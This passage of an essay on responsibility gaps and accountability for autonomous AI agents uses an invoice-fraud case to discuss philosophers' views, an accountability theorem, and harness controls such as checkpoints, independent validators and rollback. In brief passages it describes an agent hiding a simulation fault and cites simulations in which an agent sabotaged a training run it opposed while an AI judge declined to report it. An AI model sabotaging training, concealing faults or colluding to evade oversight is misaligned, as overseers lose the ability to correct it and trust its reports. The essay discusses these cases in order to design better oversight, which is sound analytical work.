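In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war, where it is much harder to accept that nobody is responsible. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who should be tried when the pilot is an AI system.

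The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns and makes its own choices may also do things that its programmers did not want and could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks punishing the officer becomes less fair the more the weapon decides for itself.

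Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel remorse if they learned they had punished it for something it didn't do. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because respect for the enemy requires at least that much. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, since nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they cause.

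This conclusion does not apply to office work, because few people believe that every lost payment must be someone's fault. Sparrow accepts that some deaths are accidents, even in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.

His case for excusing the officer is also open to question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deciding to use an unpredictable system that then kills civilians. The officer controlled the decision to launch and can answer for its recklessness. But convicting the officer of recklessness does not hold anyone responsible for choosing to kill prisoners, and the soldiers' relatives may reasonably feel that something is missing. This is perhaps the most convincing example of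 a responsibility gap. However, it depends on a machine that chooses to do wrong for its own reasons, whereas the accounts agent was deceived by a false email.

### Four gaps, and the ones that the invoice opens

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four problems with different causes. Some of them existed in large bureaucracies long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to a decision and none controlled the result. Scholars call this the *problem of many hands*.

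| Gap | What is missing | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Mostly closed: the fraudster is guilty, and the company overlooked a well-known fraud |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | Open: the employee cannot say why the bank details changed |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Does not arise: the company is private |
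| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is part of their job, and are able and willing to do it | Open: nobody set a rule about bank details |

A case in which everyone is honest is a better example of a culpability gap than the invoice, which involves a thief. Suppose that the trading company has two suppliers, Northgate Supplies and Northgate Supply, and its agent pays one of them $9,400 that the company owes the other. The agent had passed every reasonable test with similar names, and the company had required sensible checks. The supplier that received the money spent it in good faith and then went bankrupt. The company still owes the other supplier, but it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame.

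The moral accountability gap is easier to find. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who relies on an AI system's diagnosis and cannot explain it to the patient. The employee has much the same problem when the unpaid supplier calls, because the trace shows that the agent read an email and then edited a record, but may not show why the agent acted on the email.

The public accountability gap could also open if a city's benefits office used a similar agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare. A claimant could question an official, but the official no longer knew enough to answer, and the software company that did owed the public no explanation.

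The gap in active responsibility existed before the agent paid anything. Such a gap arises when people do not realise they have a duty to prevent a harm, or know it but lack the skill or motivation to act. The trading company may have assumed that the developer had dealt with false bank details, while the developer may have assumed that its customers would. This was probably the easiest gap to close, since one conversation between them might have been enough.

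Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a remedy for one responsibility gap can leave others open or widen them. A no-fault compensation scheme could pay every victim while giving engineers less reason to take care. A perfect explanation of the software's behavior after an accident does not show that anyone could have predicted the accident or felt a duty to prevent it.

### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can adapt to new technology. People who suffer a wrong look for someone to blame, but they can also ask for reasons and insist that things change.

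After the Northgate mix-up, the company could question its staff, study the trace and correct how the agent matches names. These serious responses would do much to close the moral accountability gap. But Matthias was asking whether anyone fairly deserves blame, and correcting the software does not answer that. Defining responsibility to include every sensible response to a harm would eliminate the gap only by broadening the meaning of the word.

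Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny the responsibility gap for a different reason. They argue that some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, so having no one to blame for them doesn't leave a gap. When blame is appropriate, they hold that designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine are indirectly to blame. They see the real problem as one of control, because people should build these machines so that the risk they pose is morally acceptable.

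This is probably the best reply for commercial agents. If the company's agent confused similar names too often, the people who built or deployed it deserve blame for taking an unacceptable risk. If the risk was acceptable, the mix-up was an accident. The reply is less satisfying for Sparrow's aircraft, because a deliberate massacre does not seem like an accident even if the decision to launch was reasonable.

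This view also raises the question of who decides which risks are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise an earlier proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compared AI to bridges that sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller would tolerate such failures once the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this could leave engineers to judge whether engineers had done enough. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence.

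Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. They see an older dispute behind it, about whether facts about responsibility come before the practice of holding people responsible or depend on it. That may explain why Matthias and Tigard seem to talk past each other. Matthias first asks who had control and then whether blame is fair, while Tigard starts from how people actually respond to one another.

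### Would a gap matter?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges anyone who worries about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. He thinks people need not be too concerned about gaps even if some exist.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are concerned that if people can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They also warn that victims who have nobody to resent may lose faith in moral judgement altogether or look for a scapegoat.

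Königs seems to be right about the Northgate mix-up, since the supplier can still claim its money and few people would keep resenting anyone over a late invoice. Insurance and strict liability can also meet most of the need for compensation in more serious cases.

The loss of incentive is harder to dismiss, because organisations can help to create the gaps in responsibility that later excuse them. A developer that never tests its agent on similar names can truthfully say that it did not foresee a mix-up. If that were enough to excuse it, developers would have less reason to test. People who judge whether a harm was foreseeable should therefore ask what the developer would have learned from testing.

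Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when we face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it. The staff could pretend there is a clearly correct answer, which Danaher calls *illusionism*. They could make one doctor choose and carry the burden, which he calls *responsibilisation*. They could also delegate the choice. Delegating to another person usually just moves the burden, but delegating to a machine may reduce the psychological and moral burden.

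The argument has some force in the doctor's case, since the doctor may otherwise feel guilty for years about a choice that had no good option. But somebody has to decide which facts the machine will consider and how much each counts. If the hospital tells it to favour younger patients, the hospital has made much of the tragic choice in advance and should be able to defend it. The family of the patient who dies may also want an explanation more than they want someone to punish.

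Danaher does not claim that responsibility gaps created by machines are always good. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so his argument is compatible with compensating victims. His argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap when an AI agent in an accounts department pays the wrong supplier, because that payment does not resolve a tragic choice.

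### Can someone volunteer?

People sometimes take responsibility for things that were not their fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answered Sparrow by proposing "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. If a general freely agreed to this, Sparrow could no longer object that the army had imposed the blame unfairly.

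Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the idea that people can make themselves liable to blame and punishment in this way. He defends a more modest power to take *answerability*. People can give themselves a duty to answer for a harm by saying that they take responsibility for it, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. They can do this before or after the harm.

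Kiener's version is more plausible, because nobody can become guilty of a massacre just by volunteering. But the trading company's finance director could tell the supplier, "I take responsibility for this," and the supplier could then expect the director to find out what had happened and explain it. This would help to close the moral accountability gap but leave any culpability gap open.

Its weakness is that it depends on a volunteer. The finance director may prefer to stay silent, or may persuade a junior employee to volunteer instead. The promise is also of little use if the person making it can neither see the trace nor change the agent. A company could solve much of this by naming a suitable person before it deploys an agent and making the role part of that person's job, though the duty would then no longer be purely voluntary.

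Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that the people involved with an opaque medical system jointly take on some moral responsibility for outcomes for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame. They argue that using such systems would then be permissible. Sharing responsibility lightens the burden on each person, but a patient would still need to know which of them to ask.

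### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove what Matthias argued. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether anyone could divide responsibility for an outcome among the individual members. They require a legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member can bear responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
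- *Foreseeability bound*: a member's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability that it could have given to the outcome, based on what it did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share must reach some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny fragments.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem measures an AI agent's independence by its *compound autonomy*, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. If several AI agents are involved, the theorem uses the lowest of their scores.

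The theorem applies only to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor may read an agent's recommendation and correct its diagnosis, which changes the agent's next recommendation. *C*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest such loop, and |*C*ₘᵢₙ| is the number of people and AI agents in it.

The proof has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody else can bear responsibility for them.
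2. If the compound autonomy is *A*, no member of the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, the members' shares therefore add up to at most |*C*ₘᵢₙ| × (1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

*A* > 1 − 1/|*C*ₘᵢₙ|

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the *Accountability Horizon*. If 80% of an agent's actions fall outside human approval and its epistemic autonomy is 0.7, its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so no member of the loop can bear more than 44% of the responsibility.

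| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Most they can bear together at 0.56 | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 132% | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 440% | None |

In the hypothetical worked examples, a hospital system with a loop of three scores 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67, and a trading firm with eight AI agents scores 0.621, just below it. If the firm's score rose to 0.70, 10% of the responsibility for some outcomes would belong to nobody.

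### Where the impossibility comes from

The result comes largely from combining the foreseeability bound with completeness, and the same conflict can arise without any AI. Suppose someone fires a rifle at a stranger from far away, with a 30% chance of hitting, and the bullet hits. The foreseeability bound limits the shooter's responsibility to 30%. Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to 100%, but nobody else was involved. On these axioms, the other 70% belongs to nobody.

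Most people would call the shooter fully responsible. They use foresight mainly to decide whether someone is responsible at all, and seldom set that person's share of responsibility equal to the probability of the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga support their limit partly with legal theories that scale liability to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. But those theories are for cases where it is unclear who caused the harm, and here it is clear that the shooter fired the rifle.

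Strangely, this limit implies that better safety work would widen the responsibility gap. If an agent pays the wrong account once in 100 runs, an employee who knows this can assign only a 1% probability to a wrong payment, and so can bear at most 1% of the responsibility for it. If the company improves the agent until it fails once in 1,000 runs, the employee's maximum share falls to 0.1%.

The second step of the proof also appears to fail as a general claim. Suppose that an employee and an agent form a loop, that the agent's compound autonomy is 0.56, and that a payment can only go to the right account or the wrong one. The proof implies that the employee can't assign either outcome a probability above 44%. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. An employee who knows the agent's record can predict a correct payment with 99% confidence while knowing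 nothing about the agent's beliefs. The proof uses how much a person's knowledge reveals about an outcome to limit how probable the outcome is, but these are different quantities.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. To prove this, they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%, but the lone shooter, with a probability of 30%, is a counterexample. The threshold therefore does not reliably separate systems that people can hold to account from those they cannot.

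### Loops, simulations and shared responsibility

The threshold rises with the length of the loop because each new member can carry a further share of responsibility. At a score of 0.56, each member can carry up to 44% of the responsibility, whether the loop has two members or ten. The model doesn't account for how adding people in real organisations often makes it harder for each of them to foresee what will happen, which is why scholars worry about many hands.

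The added members can also be software. If a loop of one person and two AI agents has a score of 0.56, the person can bear at most 44% of the responsibility, so the agents must bear at least 56%. The shares add up to 100% and satisfy the axioms, but the agents cannot pay the supplier or owe it an explanation.

The requirement for a loop produces an even odder result. In the original invoice case, the agent received no human feedback during the run, so the theorem does not apply, no matter how autonomous the agent was. If the agent had asked the employee about the new bank details and used the answer, they would have formed a loop of two and might have crossed the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that organisations could avoid small loops by preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same decision period, but this could make the agents worse at accepting correction.

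They also state that no amount of transparency or auditing can solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This is less of an obstacle to transparency than it sounds, because an agent's epistemic autonomy falls by definition when people can see what it believes. If the employee could read the agent's reasons before each payment, and this lowered its epistemic autonomy from 0.7 to 0.6, its score would fall to 0.48, below the threshold for a loop of two.

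Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five AI agents. In those with a suitable loop, some responsibility was left over whenever the score *A* was above the threshold of 1 − 1/|*C*ₘᵢₙ|, and none was left over below it. This result follows from their formula for the leftover share, 1 − |*C*ₘᵢₙ| × (1 − *A*), which is positive exactly when *A* is above that threshold. The simulations can confirm that the code matches the formulas. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the simulations do not show whether the model fits real systems, and they call for measurements from real deployments.

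The theorem does not apply to joint liability, because each company may owe the whole sum and there are no individual shares that must add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that assigning responsibility to groups could resolve the problem. They also note that the impossibility no longer holds if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an idea they connect with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

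Organisations can also give up one of the other requirements. If people accept that 20% of the responsibility for a harm may belong to nobody, the threshold for a loop of two rises to 0.6, and the agent that scored 0.56 falls below it. Strict liability drops the foreseeability bound. Bovens's definition of accountability does not divide responsibility into shares, so the trading company can owe its supplier a complete explanation of the Northgate mix-up even if nobody there deserves any blame.

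## The view that accountability must be built into the system that runs the agent

A company can explain a wrong payment only if it kept a usable record of how the payment came about, and it can recover the money only if it acts in time. Supporters of this view therefore want organisations to decide, before an agent starts work, what it may change, who can stop it, how to undo its mistakes and where the people it harms can complain. Most of those arrangements belong in the harness, the software around the model.

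The view does not reject liability, but DeBardeleben worries that without controls already in place, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". Public auditors take a similar view. The US Government Accountability Office sets the rules that federal managers follow to prevent fraud and improper payments, and its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes preventive controls.

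Payment fraud shows why timing matters. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters' accounts in the United States. According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team handled 3,574 incidents involving $833 million in 2025, and banks froze 61% of the money, leaving about $326 million unfrozen. Reported losses from business email compromise, the type of fraud in the invoice case, came to $3 billion that year, according to IC3.

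### The reduced-supervision paradox

An agent saves people time because they stop watching each step, but the less they watch, the more accountability depends on whatever replaces their attention. Shi and DiFranzo call this the *reduced-supervision paradox*. When the employee typed "clear the overdue invoices" and turned to other work, the job of checking the new bank details moved from the employee to the harness, which nobody had set up to do it.

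"Paradox" may be too strong, since a manager who delegates to a clerk makes much the same trade. But a clerk brings some checking habits to the job, while an agent's deployer has to make sure the checks exist.

Shi and DiFranzo identify two dangers. One is compression, in which a short report on a long run hides the step that mattered. The other is substitution, in which the system that acted also explains its actions and gives assurance that all went well. Both occurred in the invoice case, because the employee learned about the run only from the agent's statement that the overdue invoices were clear.

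They also object that the company benefits from the time it saves, while users and outsiders have to discover and prove the errors. The supplier would probably be the first to notice the fraud, when its payment didn't arrive.

### Following the payment through seven stages

To find out whether a system is accountable, Shi and DiFranzo follow one consequential action from beginning to end. A list of features is not enough, because a product may have a checkpoint for deleting files and none for sending messages. Their path has seven stages, which apply to the $9,400 payment as follows:

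1. *Permission* concerns who authorised the action and what the authority covered. The company set a $10,000 limit and let the agent edit the supplier register, but nobody decided whether it could accept new bank details.
2. *Action* means the step that carried the consequence. The payment moved the money, but the earlier edit to the supplier's record determined where it went. A reviewer who looked only at the payment would see a familiar supplier and the right amount.
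3. *Trace* is the evidence that connects the request to its effect. If the log holds all 40 steps, an engineer can work out what happened. The supplier can't see the log, and it may not record which company policy, if any, allowed the edit.
4. *Checkpoint* is the point at which someone could still have stopped the action. There was none, since the payment was below the limit.
5. *Validation* is a check on the action using evidence that did not come from the agent. Nobody made one.
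6. *Recovery* covers everything the company can do to repair the effect. It can restore the old bank details in seconds, but it needs a bank's help to get the $9,400 back.
7. *Contestation* is the supplier's chance to challenge the payment and have someone review it. The supplier can phone the company or sue it. But it has no reference number for the payment, and whoever answers the phone may be unable to read the trace.

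The path first breaks at permission, which was vague, but the missing checkpoint was probably the easiest fault to fix. Despite this vagueness, a rule that paused any payment to recently changed bank details would have given the company a chance to catch the fraud.

The pause would have helped only if it came with the right information. Shi and DiFranzo want a travel-booking agent to display the exact itinerary, the final price and the travellers affected before it buys anything. Asking only "Shall I proceed?" gives the customer too little information. An accounts employee would likewise need to see the old and new account numbers and know that the new one came from an email.

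They do not want to interrupt every action seven times. An agent that only reads an invoice may need no human checkpoint, but one that makes a payment needs more evidence and review beforehand, because a mistaken payment is harder to correct.

### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo then examined how much of this path an outsider can reconstruct from public documents about agents. They started from well-known work on subjects such as tool use, security and harness design, and searched academic databases, technical documentation and company engineering notes for more. A document qualified if it met three conditions:

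- It described a system that could do more than produce a single text reply.
- It revealed at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world.
- It gave enough detail to assess at least two functions of the harness.

The final set contained 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks.

One person coded every document and counted a function as clearly present only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form received full marks for contestability only if the document also described how somebody would review the complaint.

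| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent reaches its tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

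Most documents therefore explain what an agent can do far better than they explain how anyone can stop it or repair damage it causes. Many fall in the "partial" column because they mention human review or rollback without specifying when the review takes place or which effects people can undo. The only clear case of contestability came from general work on designing AI that people can challenge, and did not concern a running agent.

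Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the documents, but few of them described a way to notify the people affected or let them challenge the action. This literature often describes someone in the supplier's position as a person an agent might harm, but much less often as someone with a right to complain.

The audit has serious limits, most of which Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the counts do not measure how common these controls are among agents in use. No second coder checked the judgements. The audit also covers only what is public, and a company may have good controls that it does not describe. Figures from Anthropic suggest that many do, since 80% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Researchers writing about a new coding method also have little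 reason to include a complaints procedure. Still, the imbalance appeared in both groups of documents. Traces were clear in 28 of the 46 research papers and nine of the 17 other sources, while recovery was clear in two of the research papers and none of the other sources.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 widely used agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and ten gave users detailed traces of their actions. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. The index relies on public information, and some of these products have surely changed since. But it suggests that a buyer comparing agents would have struggled to learn how each one handles mistakes.

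### Separating the proposer from the approver and auditor

DeBardeleben argues that whatever process proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. He calls this design principle *engineered heterogeneity*. It adapts the old practice of separating duties, under which the clerk who adds a supplier to the books does not also pay that supplier.

DeBardeleben's main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could get it to finish by hiding the fault. He would divide the work. One process drafts a change to the simulation, and a critic uses the draft and the diagnostic evidence to assess whether the change would alter the scientific meaning of the result. Sensitive changes then need additional approval. The software that carries out the changes can reach only a staging queue or a restricted project space, so a bad change cannot spread through the whole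 computing system.

An auditor later looks across many decisions, which matters because an agent can weaken its checks gradually, through changes that each look reasonable on their own. In the accounts department, an auditor who reviewed a month of runs might notice that the agent had accepted every change of bank details that arrived by email, even if only one was fraudulent.

DeBardeleben claims only that dividing the work this way means more things would have to go wrong before a harmful action passed unnoticed. The division does not guarantee safety, because the critic and the proposer may share a blind spot, or an attacker may deceive both.

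### Does a second AI model count as independent?

The obvious way to keep approval affordable is to have a second AI model do it. Its value depends on whether it catches the first model's mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To measure how many independent opinions the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

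*n*ₑff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and nine models count as nine. If the models always fail together, *φ* is 1 and nine count as one. On the main dataset *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an enormous panel could not exceed about 2.6.

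The majority vote was right on 72.0% of those questions, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

The same correlation can show what a second model might add in the accounts department. Suppose that each of two models misses 10% of fraudulent changes to bank details. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.391, both would miss 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. That is over four times as many as the company might expect if it assumed independence, but the second model would still be worth having, because it would catch more than half of the frauds that the first one missed.

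Fraud checks could produce a different correlation, since Kohli tested models that are now outdated, using language questions on which people often disagree. But more accurate models are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlations among individually accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models tend to make the same errors as decision models, which are cheaper and faster, so using a different type of AI judge may not help much either.

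An AI judge can also share an inclination with the agent it reviews. DeBardeleben cites Anthropic simulations in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the trace and declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection to the training.

In the invoice case, the evidence matters more than the choice of model. A second model that read the same forged email would have had the same reason to believe it, even if another company had built the model. A simple rule that compares the account number with one the supplier has confirmed by phone is a more independent check, though it requires no intelligence. IC3 similarly advises businesses never to change payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient.

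A second model can be an effective check on the first if it has evidence the first lacked and the power to stop the action. Shi and DiFranzo want companies to state what evidence a validator receives, how it differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. Without those details, customers can learn very little from the word "verified".

### What it takes to undo an action

"Reversible" is also a less simple idea than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level scale for how far people can undo what an agent's tools do. Restoring things exactly as they were has three requirements:

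- The organisation must have a full record of the previous state.
- It must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A log may provide the record, but it can't satisfy the other two requirements. The edit to the supplier register met all three until the agent used it to make a payment. Once the money reached the fraudster's account, the company could no longer restore the previous state by itself.

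Undoing an agent's action can also cause harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file an agent had edited, they erased legitimate changes someone else had made afterwards. If the trading company replaced its whole supplier register with yesterday's copy, it could lose every genuine update from today.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a more careful method. The harness logs each important step, and developers pair actions with ways of reversing them. If a task fails beyond repair, the software undoes the logged steps, starting with the latest. In the invoice case, it would ask the bank to recall the money and then restore the supplier's details. Because the undo steps come from the log, they do not depend on the model working out how to fix its own mistake.

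The bank may refuse the recall or find the account empty. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which software can restore only in part. Returning the agent to its state before it read the forged email does not recover the $9,400, a limit that is easy to forget when a product advertises an undo button.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, recommends linking every effect an agent has on the outside world to the records that justified it. A company that discovered a forged email could then find every payment that had relied on it. However, research on recovery seems thin, as only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any rollback mechanism.

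### Giving outsiders a way to complain

People must be able to identify the action that harmed them before they can contest it. Shi and DiFranzo would give each consequential action an identifier and show affected outsiders the part that concerns them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. An affected supplier, for example, should not need access to the employee's software or the original instruction.

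At little cost, the company could write to a supplier's existing contact address whenever the supplier's bank details change, giving a reference number and a phone number. If the company also delayed payment by a day, the supplier could object before the money was sent.

The company would have to keep the trace long enough for a complaint to arrive. A supplier that allows 60 days for payment may not notice a problem for two months, so a log that the company deletes after 30 days would be useless to the supplier.

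### Surveillance, cost and records that nobody judges

A detailed trace of an agent's work also records the people around it, and may include employees' messages, customers' details and how quickly each clerk answers approval requests. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47 said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

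Surveillance can therefore damage the evidence it is meant to provide. In the survey, 50 of the 100 respondents reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better, so the results do not show that it is usually harmful. The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, and results for agents could differ.

Shi and DiFranzo accept the objection and reject the idea of logging as much as possible. They would limit what a company records, how long it keeps the records and who may see them. An engineer may need to see all 40 steps, while the supplier needs to see only the change to its bank details and the payment. These limits are sensible, but the company enforces them, and a manager who wants to rank clerks by speed may be tempted to ignore them. A written ban on using the trace to assess staff would be more convincing if employees could also complain about breaches.

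Controls also take time. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly, it suggests, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 stops, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would get about 1,575 approval requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 13 hours of staff time, and people who see that many requests may stop reading them.

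Choosing more carefully when an agent must stop for approval can sometimes give a company much more protection with very few extra interruptions. A basic rule that required approval whenever an agent tried to change something produced 1,895 stops in the harmless runs and caught the harmful action in 18 of 29 successful attacks. The rules that Waghmare and Sufi designed also stopped agents that tried to contact outside addresses after reading data. They added nine stops and caught all 29. The test replayed old records from a single model, and the improvement depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

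A narrow checkpoint makes the most sense for invoices. Under the negligence formula, a $5 call to confirm new bank details can easily pay for itself, but a call for every payment would be much harder to justify.

The most fundamental objection follows from Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a log makes nobody accountable if no forum judges it. Shi and DiFranzo add that visible logging can make delegation look responsible without giving anyone the power to intervene or obtain a repair.

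This defeats any version of the view that requires only a trace. It does less damage to a version that also requires a way to contest what the agent did, but it still shows that engineers cannot provide accountability on their own. They can attach an identifier to a payment and preserve the evidence behind it, but the company must still appoint someone who will hear the supplier's complaint, can read the trace and has the authority to pay. A court or regulator must also be able to step in if that person refuses.

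## The view that agents should have legal duties or standing of their own

When the accounts agent sent $9,400 to a fraudster, the law could apply to the trading company, the developer and the bank, but not to the agent. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as a human or a company. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system is a legal person yet.

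Some people who want the law to apply to the agent itself would give agents legal duties but no rights. Others would give them limited standing, so that they could hold money, sign contracts and face lawsuits. A few philosophers think an agent could be morally responsible for what it does. These views do not depend on one another. For example, a court can order a company to pay damages without deciding whether companies can feel guilt.

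### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an agent should serve its principal only within the law. They call an agent that obeys even unlawful orders an "AI henchman". They propose making agents *legal actors*, which would have duties but no rights. A court could then treat an action as the agent's own and decide whether it broke a duty. Small children are already in the reverse position, with many legal rights and few duties.

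They base their argument on what agents can do. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could recognise an attempted murder. Current models can read laws and reason about them with some reliability. Many offences require intent, which a machine may not have, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts usually have to infer people's intentions from outward evidence. They think courts could do something similar for agents.

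An agent has no money to pay a fine, so people would still face the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making developers, deployers or users liable if their agents are not built to follow the law, and letting people cancel a bad contract that a lawless agent induced them to sign. For some high-stakes uses, they would require agents to pass a test before deployment. They favor this most strongly for government work, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits.

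This would add little in the invoice example, because the employee gave a lawful instruction and the agent believed a false email. It would matter more if the employee had told the agent to backdate invoices to avoid tax. A duty of care could also help, because a court could ask whether a careful clerk would have phoned the supplier.

It is uncertain whether developers can build such agents reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a trained model is not code in the usual sense, so developers cannot simply write obedience into it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a clerk who asks a supplier for a discount causes little trouble, but an agent that asks 10,000 suppliers every hour could disrupt a market without breaking any existing law.

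### Agents that can hold money and be sued

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. An agent could have the power to sign contracts and a duty to pay damages, but no vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

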